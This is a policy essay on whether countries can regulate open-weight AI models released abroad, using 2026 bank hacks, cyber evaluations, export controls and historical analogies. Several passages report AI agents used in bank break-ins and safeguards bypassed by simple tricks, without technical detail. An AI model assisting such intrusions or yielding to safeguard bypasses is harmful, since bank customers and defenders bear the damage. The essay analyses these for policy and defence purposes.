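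Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) supports the point about defenders with the Hugging Face break-in, where a Chinese open-weight model helped after hosted models had refused. That benefit crossed a border without anyone's approval. But this is one case, and a hosted provider could have helped just as well by giving verified security teams a less restricted model.

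The comparison with open-source software is weaker. When someone finds a flaw in such software, the maintainers publish a fix and most users want to install it. But if the flaw is that a model helps people break into banks, people using it to do that won't install a fix. Many signatories also sell chips, hosting or products built on free models, so they have a financial interest in the outcome. They may still be right about the benefits, many of which AISI, the British institute, also acknowledges.

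### The South Korean bank breaches

The best recent example of harm from misuse that apparently crossed a border is a series of break-ins at South Korean financial companies, which came to light on 30 September 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the break-ins exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. The data taken from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

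The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's servers and published its analysis in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). ARTEX is a Chinese program that directs an AI model to look for weaknesses in a network and attack them. The suspect may be a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

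If the suspect was in China, a South Korean ban on the models would not have stopped him. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek's app in 2025, but he did not need a South Korean app store. In the formula, f was well above 0.

The case is much weaker evidence that published weights made the difference. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) lists two open models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and one hosted model, Grok 4.6. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker likely reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access, so he probably used it as a hosted model too.

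Published weights may still have helped the attacker indirectly, since anyone can set up a service that runs an open model, and a customer who loses one account can open another elsewhere. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee call the breaches an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. That is fair only with the qualification that the published findings don't show he would have failed with hosted models alone.

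CrowdStrike also blames the banks. Its view, as reported in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), is that the AI supplied the tools and weak security let the hacker in. This matters for a country in B's position because f isn't fixed. A country that can't keep a model out can still make its banks harder to break into.

South Korea has started to do this, under some pressure. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion in 11 days, about 3 percent. The breaches may not explain the whole drop, since customers move money for many reasons. The banks are hiring specialists and using AI to test their own systems, and the authorities are considering loosening the rules on separating bank networks so that banks can use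 more AI in their defence.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The danger of a published model depends partly on how capable the best open models are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that needed someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. This fits CAISI's separate judgment that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February.

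AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it had few such networks and none had defenders trying to stop the attack. A long run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for the comparable hosted model, so the same budget would pay for nearly twice as many attempts.

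AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match the big jump Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came close within weeks. On 14 August the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

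Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic for *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

Anthropic sells a competing product, so it benefits from the comparison. But CAISI, which has no competing product, also found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security firm Irregular got a more modest result. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best score Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading hosted ones.

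The House committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer a safe six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month lag isn't very different from a six-month one, but a model five months behind can now do serious damage.

Those months are useful to defenders. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Someone must still write a patch for each flaw, and every bank and hospital that uses the software must install it. But the same weights would do less damage if released months later, so a regulator may reduce the harm by delaying a release, even if it never refuses one.

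Zhipu thinks this kind of head start is unfair. According to Baptista and Chen, it argues that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools, not just the organisations an American company selects. That is a reasonable complaint about who gets protected first, but it doesn't answer the critics Baptista and Chen cite, who worry about what happens to the safeguards after release.

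### If a similar model is already available

A developer can object that its model adds little risk because attackers already have something similar. OpenAI relied on this argument in 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how the company retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it.

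The argument is sound but incomplete. If an equally capable open model is already on thousands of disks, refusing to approve another prevents very little harm. A wrong approval also does less damage if someone else would have published an equivalent model six weeks later, because it only brings that damage forward by six weeks.

But Özcan and colleagues call the standard a moving target, and the releases of summer 2026 support this. GLM-5.2 came out in June. Kimi K3's weights followed in late July, and CAISI found that it beat GLM-5.2, with a score of 32 percent on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 overtook both about a month later. Each developer could compare its model with the previous one and call the difference small. If regulators approve ten releases in a row, each 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model before the first.

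The comparison also has to be with models that attackers can use. A hosted model with equal abilities isn't equivalent if its safeguards hold and its provider bans people who misuse it. The leading American models averaged about 76 percent on ExploitBench, but attackers could not necessarily get that level of help from them.

The claim that somebody else will publish an equivalent anyway is also somewhat circular, because it is true only if another country lets them. If all ten regulators reason this way, each can point to the other nine, and the model comes out even though none of them thought it was safe. A regulator would do better to compare a new model with a fixed level of danger and ask how long defenders need before they can cope with it.

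### Attacks abroad with hosted models

Hosted models enable attacks abroad too, as the use of Grok in South Korea suggests. This weakens the claim that open weights create a wholly new problem between countries.

A mistaken approval does more harm when the weights are public because the harm lasts longer. Suppose a dangerous model does one unit of harm a month. If the model is hosted and its provider notices after two months and cuts off the attackers, the total is two units. If the weights are public, the harm continues until defenders have fixed whatever the model can exploit, and if that takes two years, the total is 24 units. These numbers are also made up, and attacks would probably become less effective as defences improved, but the gap would remain large.

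In practice, the provider's control is also imperfect. Attackers open accounts under false names or buy access from resellers who don't check identities. The provider may take a long time to notice, especially if each request looks like ordinary security work. But it keeps records that can help investigators, and its improvements to safeguards apply to everyone who uses the model through its servers. If B's government traces an attack to a hosted model, it can ask the provider to close the account, and ask A to insist. Neither request would stop an attacker who runs the weights on his own machines, so B would have to find him.

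## Can controls in the developer's own country replace import controls?

A government could stop the weights much more easily before anyone publishes them. Until then, they sit on servers that one company controls, and the government of the country where the company works knows where to find its managers. That government can forbid the release and fine or arrest people who go ahead anyway. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after publication, even the developer has lost control of the weights.

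Country B has no power to stop a developer in country A from releasing a model. It can threaten the company with fines or loss of access to B's market, but a company that gives its model away may have little to lose there. If A's government allows the release, B has to accept it, so B needs A to refuse on its behalf, which it has never needed for a drug or an airliner.

A's most obvious tool is export control. Cremean (2026) defines American export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The American and Chinese rules matter most.

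### American rules stop at publication

The US Commerce Department's export regulations cover goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. They exclude most technology and software that someone has published, which means making it available to the public, for example on a public website, with no restriction on passing it on. This exclusion lets scientists print papers and programmers share code without asking the government first, but it also lets an American developer post its model weights without an export licence.

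In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control weights for the first time. Its rule created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Gomes notes that the rule applied only to a narrow class because it excluded models with public weights. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

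The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since guarding a model's weights achieves little when people can download something better. But this meant that a Chinese developer could loosen American controls on American models by publishing a good enough model of its own.

The rule never had much effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the Commerce Department still wasn't enforcing 4E091 in June 2026.

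The government could narrow the exclusion for published material. Since 2020, the exclusion has not covered files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. A similar exception for dangerous weights would require a developer to get a licence before posting them.

The US government could also check models through the voluntary pre-release review that Hess describes, but that review reportedly leaves out American open-weight models. MacCarthy argues that it should cover them. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because if reviewers miss a danger, the government can still act on a hosted model but cannot recall published weights.

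### How Washington switched off two hosted models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. This included foreigners inside the United States, because American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. The decision came after an Amazon researcher found that the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic hosts, could be bypassed in a way that might help people carry out cyberattacks. According to Reddie, Amazon's chief executive told officials about the finding.

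Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards.

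It isn't clear that the department had the authority to issue the order. The weights never left Anthropic's control, and lawyers disagree about whether using a model over a network is an export. Anthropic also objected that the same trick worked on models that had been on the market for months. But even if the order was a mistake, Anthropic could undo its effects by switching the models back on.

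The same letter could not have switched off a model whose weights were public. A government that wrongly withholds weights can release them next month, but it can't recall weights it wrongly approved for release. This is a reason to be more careful about approving open models than hosted ones, but American policy currently does the reverse.

### China's draft export catalogue

China has been considering controls that apply more directly to weights. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, cites a July Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release.

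On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Exports of 14 of them would be prohibited, and the other 26 would need a licence.

The prohibited group includes AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it also includes core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. The restricted group includes AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities.

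It also includes the biggest general models. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft item by item and finds that a model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in the American rule;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

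Kimi K3's weights are already public, but a new model of its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, would need a licence. Kimi K3 almost certainly falls below the threshold in the first test, which is ten times the EU's. Reaching it would have taken about 160 trillion tokens of training text. A smaller model could be just as dangerous and fall below both thresholds, in which case it would need a licence only if its ranking required one.

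The rules for open releases are much less strict than this list suggests. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the commerce ministry as saying that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, so companies could basically export as soon as they file. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would not be controlled at all. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and other online services, but a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad.

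The registration requirement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register with China's commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. Registration is not a licence. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered models for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some models it had not yet released, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

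The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the final catalogue may differ from the draft. The two countries' rules compare roughly as follows:

| | United States | China, under the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use a hosted model | Licence required for two models in June 2026, then lifted | No licence |
| A company privately sends weights abroad | Licence for the largest closed models under the 2025 rule, which the government doesn't enforce | Licence for restricted models, sometimes automatic |
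| A developer publishes new weights | No licence | Automatic licence for restricted models |
| Someone shares weights that are already public | No licence | No licence |

### Control before publication, or none

Both countries stop controlling a technology once it is public. This is sensible, since punishing people for sharing a file that everyone already has would frustrate many researchers without protecting anyone. But it means that any control meant to prevent publication has to take effect beforehand.

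If a Chinese company published the weights of a restricted model without permission, the ministry might punish the company, but anyone else in China could then send copies abroad without a licence. The exemption, as the ministry describes it, does not exclude weights released without permission. The same would be true if a thief posted the weights, so control before publication also depends on how well the developer guards them.

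If officials grant the automatic licence to everyone who files, the ministry will have a record of each release but won't have prevented any. In its explanation, the ministry doesn't mention a safety test that a model must pass first. This isn't approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's terms, because nobody uses test results to decide whether the company may release the model.

Still, China would have a pre-publication procedure, which the American export rules lack. Officials could turn it into a real check by making licences for some models discretionary. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, says Beijing is not shutting off the outflow now but is making clear that it can.

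How officials classify models could matter even more. A model that is very good at hacking can also write malicious code. If the ministry classified such a model as a prohibited technology for generating malicious code, the automatic licence presumably wouldn't help, and the developer could not publish it. If the ministry classified it only as a large model, the developer could publish it after filing a form. Officials will misclassify some models, and CNAS warns that if a badly drawn rule lets an open model through, the model spreads worldwide.

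### Free speech

A licence to publish closely resembles censorship, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution severely restricts. Whether the amendment would block such a licence depends largely on whether weights count as speech. American courts have given source code some protection, partly because programmers use it to explain ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It suggests the FAA's type certificates and the FDA's staged approvals as templates for licensing AI.

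An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech", though it admits this is contestable. If they are pure speech, restrictions on them would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and that its rule restricts no more speech than necessary.

Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the file itself, since people don't learn anyone's opinion by reading its 2.8 trillion numbers. But courts haven't settled the question, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

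Those protections could change how a regulator works. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. Drug regulation puts the burden on the company, so Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because the manufacturer had not shown that it was safe. If she had needed to prove to a judge in 1960 that it was dangerous, she would have lost. Under rules like *Freedman*'s, a regulator of AI weights could block a model that had demonstrably helped testers carry out attacks, but would have trouble blocking one only because the developer's evidence of safety was weak.

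This American problem is less important than it sounds for a country in B's position, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. China's government faces no comparable obstacle. Webster writes that it can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

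### Reasons to let the weights out

Webster lists several benefits to China from open models. The models put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut the prices of American rivals. They may also improve foreigners' opinion of China and send business to its cloud companies. Releasing open models helps startups attract investors and staff. American export controls limit these startups' supply of chips, so they struggle to serve users and train the next model at the same time. Publishing the weights eases this problem because other people can run the model on their own hardware.

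American supporters of open models make a similar case. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the rest of the world toward Chinese models. A second Just Security article objects that export controls would force developers to check who their customers are, "destroying the core of open access". That is true, because such a control would have to stop developers from publishing weights and allow them to send weights only to people they have checked.

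These benefits create a problem even if A's regulator judges the risk perfectly. Suppose that publishing a model is worth three units to A and does one unit of harm in each of ten countries, including A. A gains three and loses one, so it publishes. Together, the ten countries gain only those three units and lose ten. Unlike the losses in the calculation about lenient regulators, this one does not come from a regulator's mistake.

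A release can also benefit other countries. If free access to the model were worth two units to each of the other nine, they would gain 18 in total and the release would be a good idea. A has no particular reason to count those gains either. A government that considers only its own country's interests will approve some releases that leave the world worse off and block others that would do more good than harm.

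Webster's account of what might lead Beijing to tighten its rules fits this pattern. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because they already watch Chinese internet users closely and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. On that view, an attack on a Chinese bank would give Beijing more reason to act than the attacks on South Korean banks.

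### Developers who move

If one country makes publication difficult, a developer could publish from another. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls may lead to "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which companies choose the country whose rules suit them, and may leave governments knowing less about where models go.

A finished model is easier to control, because the developer must export the weights to a more lenient country before publishing them from there. China's draft would require a licence for privately transferring a restricted model abroad. The American rule of 2025 would also have covered such transfers, although American developers had no reason to make them when they could publish freely at home.

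It is harder to stop a company from training its next model somewhere else. The company would need staff, electricity and many advanced chips in the new country, and only a few countries can offer all of these at the necessary scale. Moving a laboratory to avoid one refusal would probably not be worth it, but a company that expected to be refused every year might open its next laboratory abroad. A smaller developer could move more easily, and one welcoming country is enough, as the calculation about the weakest regulator shows. Controls at home can therefore give defenders more time, but they are not a permanent solution.

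### Controls that serve the exporting country

The two governments also have aims other than protecting foreigners. An opinion article in Lawfare says American policy rests on the assumption that the United States can keep its best models for itself and deny them to rivals. The June order fits that description fairly well. It cut off citizens of allied countries along with everyone else, and Reddie reports that when the department first relaxed it, major American firms and government agencies got access. American defenders were therefore the first to regain any help the models gave in finding security flaws.

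China's commerce ministry gives safety reasons for its draft. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministry's concern that people could use AI-generated malicious code to attack information infrastructure. But the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for making perovskite solar cells, which threaten only competing manufacturers. In the Global Times report, a Chinese professor of trade says the catalogue helps prevent other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

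A model that is restricted only because it ranks in the world's top ten stops being restricted when enough rivals overtake it, though it is as dangerous as before. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as promising to remove technologies from its export control catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a lead, but a safety regulator would ask whether defenders had caught up with the model rather than whether other developers had.

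B may still benefit, because a government that keeps its best weights secret for selfish reasons also keeps them away from criminals in B. But the government no longer minds giving away its second-best models, which, like GLM-5.3, can still be dangerous.

Exporting countries sometimes control products to protect foreign buyers. After the cough syrup deaths in the Gambia and Uzbekistan, India began requiring exporters in June 2023 to have cough syrup tested at an approved laboratory before shipping it. The Gambia could not test syrups itself, so a check in India was more useful to it than its own right to refuse imports. India had a strong commercial motive because the deaths threatened the reputation of a very large export industry. A developer that publishes weights also wants a good reputation, but being known for a model that is good at hacking may attract as many users as it puts off.

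## What happened in other fields where one country's release reached everyone?

Other countries have no vote when a government lets its developers publish weights. Governments have faced something similar with viruses that people released to kill rabbits, with gun designs and encryption software posted online, and with cars that a neighbouring country had approved. They may soon face it with gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population. None of these matches open weights exactly:

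| Release | How it spreads | Equipment it needs | Whether anyone can recall it | Where the harm falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit viruses | By itself, often with farmers' help | None | No | Wherever there are rabbits |
| Gene drives | Through breeding | None | Probably not | Wherever the species lives |
| Printable-gun files | By download | A printer, some metal parts and ammunition | No, but police can seize guns | Near the gun |
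| Encryption code | By download | An ordinary computer | No | On victims of crimes that it helps to hide |
| EU-approved cars | By sale | A car factory | Yes | On and near the roads |
| Open weights | By download | Anything from a laptop to a rack of servers | No | On users, and on victims of misuse anywhere |

### The rabbit virus that New Zealand refused

Settlers brought rabbits to New Zealand in the 1840s, and by the 1880s they were devastating large areas of land. From 1948 to the late 1970s the government paid between 50 and 85 percent of the cost of controlling them, then gradually passed that cost to farmers. *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), a review by the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, reports that by 1992 about 28 percent of farms in the worst-affected areas were no longer financially viable.

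The farmers' best hope was rabbit calicivirus, which Australian scientists were testing, partly with New Zealand government money. In October 1995 the Australians discovered that it had escaped from an island quarantine station and was killing rabbits on the mainland. The following year, a New Zealand group applied for permission to import it.

The Ministry of Agriculture refused the application on 2 July 1997 because it thought that scientists understood the disease poorly, that the virus might not control rabbits very well, and that the applicants' plan for managing it was inadequate. It did not think the danger to people or other animals was enough to justify a refusal.

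By August somebody had smuggled the virus into the country anyway, and farmers were spreading it by mincing the organs of dead rabbits in kitchen blenders and putting the mixture on bait. According to the Otago Daily Times' *1997*, officials who went to the first infected farms were already saying privately that they could not eradicate it. The government soon made it legal to spread the virus. In March 1998 New Zealand's Parliament passed the *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998*, which changed how existing laws applied to the virus.

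The smuggling also seems to have made the next release easier. In 2017 a regional council applied to introduce a Korean strain of the virus. MPI's *Application for approval of use of rabbit haemorrhagic virus disease RHDV1 K5* explains that the environmental regulator had decided the strain was not a "new organism" under New Zealand law. That category covers species that were absent in July 1998, so the Korean strain probably fell outside it because the smuggled virus was already in the country by then. The council still needed approval under two other laws. Developers make a similar argument about weights when they say a new model adds little risk because a similar one is already available.

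Some of the harm fell on people who had never wanted the virus. Years later the SPCA, an animal charity, was still reporting frequent deaths among pet and farmed rabbits, according to the NZ Herald. A farmers' leader replied that people who wanted to keep rabbits should vaccinate them. That was a fair point, since a vaccine existed, but the release had left rabbit owners to pay for it.

The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment thought the smuggling had been "highly probable". Farmers were under severe financial pressure and knew the research well, and ministers had told them for years that biological control was the answer. The review criticised the ministry for either not assessing the risk of smuggling properly or considering it somebody else's job. It also said that biosecurity laws depend largely on people's willingness to obey them, and that many normally law-abiding farmers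 had been unwilling to do so.

A government that wants to ban a useful model should expect some of the same trouble, and not only from criminals. But a ban is less hopeless than the comparison suggests. One smuggler was enough to infect the whole country because rabbits and insects carried the virus from farm to farm. Weights don't spread by themselves, so a government can still reduce the number of users by pressuring download sites and cloud companies.

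In another respect, weights are harder to deal with than calicivirus. New Zealand's officials had good evidence that the virus infected only rabbits, whereas users can retrain a model for purposes that nobody tested.

In 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a French doctor, wanted to get rid of the rabbits on his walled estate west of Paris. He obtained myxoma virus from a laboratory in Switzerland and injected two of the rabbits with it, without asking any regulator. Within about two years the disease had killed the great majority of France's wild rabbits and spread to several neighbouring countries. It reached England in 1953, possibly with human help.

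A French court gave Armand-Delille a small fine, and landowners and foresters later honoured him with a medal. The British government tried and failed to contain the first outbreaks. The disease was already spreading on its own by the time Parliament made it an offence to spread it deliberately in 1954.

### Gene drives

An animal normally passes on one of its two copies of each gene, so a new gene reaches about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share. The usual engineered version makes a molecular tool that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. The animal then has two copies of the drive and passes it to nearly all of its offspring.

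The effect builds up very quickly. Suppose that the drive copies itself every time, does the animals no harm, and starts in 1 percent of the gene copies in a population that mates at random. An animal passes on a copy without the drive only if neither of its own two copies started with it. The share of copies without the drive is therefore squared in each generation. After nine generations it is

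0.99⁵¹² ≈ 0.006

So the drive has gone from 1 percent of the copies to more than 99 percent, which could take about a year in mosquitoes. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1 percent. Real drives would spread more slowly, because some animals develop resistance and some drives are designed to weaken their carriers.

The main reason to build a gene drive is to fight malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them African children. The research group Target Malaria hopes to use one to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry the disease. No one has reported a release of an engineered gene drive into the wild, so governments have had the unusual chance to write the rules before one happens.

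The main treaty on genetically modified organisms is the Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000. More than 170 parties have joined, but the United States has not. Before anyone first ships a living modified organism to another country for release there, the importing country must receive notice. It can then assess the risk and refuse, and its silence doesn't count as consent. This import check works for a crate of modified seeds, but a modified mosquito can fly from Burkina Faso to Ghana without going through it.

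The treaty has a separate article for unintentional movements. If a country learns of a release on its territory that may carry a modified organism across a border and is likely to do significant harm to biodiversity, it must notify the countries that could be affected and consult them about what to do, but they have no veto. Members must also take appropriate measures to prevent such movements, such as requiring a risk assessment before a first release.

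Some governments and campaigners wanted a moratorium on gene drives. In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol, compromised by calling on governments to consider releases, even experimental ones, only after a case-by-case scientific risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. They also said that whoever plans a release should, where appropriate, seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities it might affect. In 2024 the members of the Cartagena Protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on how to assess the risks.

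The compromise isn't binding, and "seek or obtain" leaves room for someone to ask, be refused and go ahead anyway. It does include the principle that people who can't keep something out need a say before its release. With gene drives, it is at least fairly clear who to ask, because biologists know roughly where a mosquito species lives. The equivalent for open weights would be to ask every country, and giving them all a veto would block most safe models too.

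Biologists may also be able to build the limits into the organism. Kevin Esvelt and Neil Gemmell argued in 2017 that releasing a standard gene drive for conservation would be much like creating a new invasive species. They favoured designs that lose their power to spread after some generations, so that one country could try a drive without deciding for its neighbours. Open weights have no good equivalent. A developer could tie a model to particular chips or make it stop working after a year, but some users will remove the restriction unless the developer makes that impossible, in which case the model is no longer really open.

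### Printable guns

In May 2013 the Texan group Defense Distributed published files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in roughly two days. The US State Department then asked the group to take them down while it decided whether publishing them required an arms export licence. The group complied, but the files were already on file-sharing sites, where anyone could still get them.

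The American government acted before any foreign government could do much, but it was still too late to stop the files from spreading. Foreign governments arguably had more reason to worry. An American criminal could usually find a better gun more easily than he could print a Liberator, but guns were much harder to buy in Britain or Japan.

The group's founder, Cody Wilson, sued on free-speech grounds. In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let him publish, but several American states objected and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. The 2020 rule requiring a licence to post such files came after this dispute, but it binds people under American jurisdiction, and gun designers elsewhere have carried on. In 2020 a designer in Germany published the design for a semi-automatic weapon that people could build without any part that European law controls. Rebels have since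 used the weapon against Myanmar's military government, and European police have seized copies from criminals.

Still, a person who had the Liberator's design file also needed a printer, some skill, a metal firing pin and a cartridge to make and fire the gun. Governments that could not keep the file out could still control cartridges and punish people for making or owning the gun. In 2014 Japanese police arrested a man who had several printed guns at home but no ammunition, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

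Large models currently need much more expensive equipment than a printed gun does, so this kind of control could work better for them. But a criminal can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, which he can't do with a cartridge. Someone with a model can also attack a bank on another continent and run many copies at once, whereas a printed gun threatens only people within range of the person holding it.

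### Encryption code

Encryption offers supporters of open weights a better precedent. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email strongly enough to frustrate intelligence agencies. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Copies soon spread abroad, and customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996.

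The export restriction covered software but not books, so Zimmermann's supporters printed the program's source code and exported it lawfully. Volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program.

Some governments also tried to restrict the use of encryption within their own countries. France required people to get permission to use strong encryption but gave up most of that control in 1999. In January 2000 the United States began letting people publish encryption source code without waiting for a licence, as long as they sent the government a copy or told it where to find one. Similarly, China's draft rules for open-weight models would let companies publish essentially as soon as they file.

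Officials had warned that strong encryption would help criminals and terrorists hide, and sometimes it has. But it also protects online banking, medical records and private messages, and few people would now want to do without it. This is good evidence that a government can greatly overestimate the danger of publishing something.

The encryption case is weaker evidence about AI models, because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A thief can hide his messages with PGP, but he can't use it to break into a bank's computers. A model that is good at finding security flaws might help him do that. The case also gives little guidance on models that could help someone make a pathogen.

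### How the diesel scandal changed European car approval

Countries can stop cars at a border, but EU members gave up that power over each other's approved cars by law. A manufacturer applies to one national authority of its choice for a type-approval, the car industry's version of a type certificate. Under the current regulation (European Union, 2024), the other members may not stop a compliant car from going on sale, except under safeguard clauses. They don't get the 90 days they have to examine another member's assessment of a medicine.

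In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In ordinary driving, the cars polluted far more than the law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, roughly 8.5 million of them in Europe, where national authorities had approved them.

A European approval allowed the cars to be sold throughout Europe, but not in the United States. American authorities began investigating after a university team drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. If the United States had been bound by Europe's approvals, it would have had less reason to investigate.

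The exhaust harmed people beyond the drivers, mostly near the roads but sometimes across a border. Jonson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that diesel cars and vans of all makes caused about 5,000 early deaths a year in Europe by exceeding their emission limits.

Europe's rules also made it hard to correct the mistake. According to *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*, a set of answers from the European Commission, the country that had approved a car had to coordinate any recall, but this worked badly. In 2016, for example, German officials concluded that some Fiats reduced their emission controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test lasted. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed. Germany had to ask the Commission to mediate, and in 2017 the Commission started legal proceedings against Italy.

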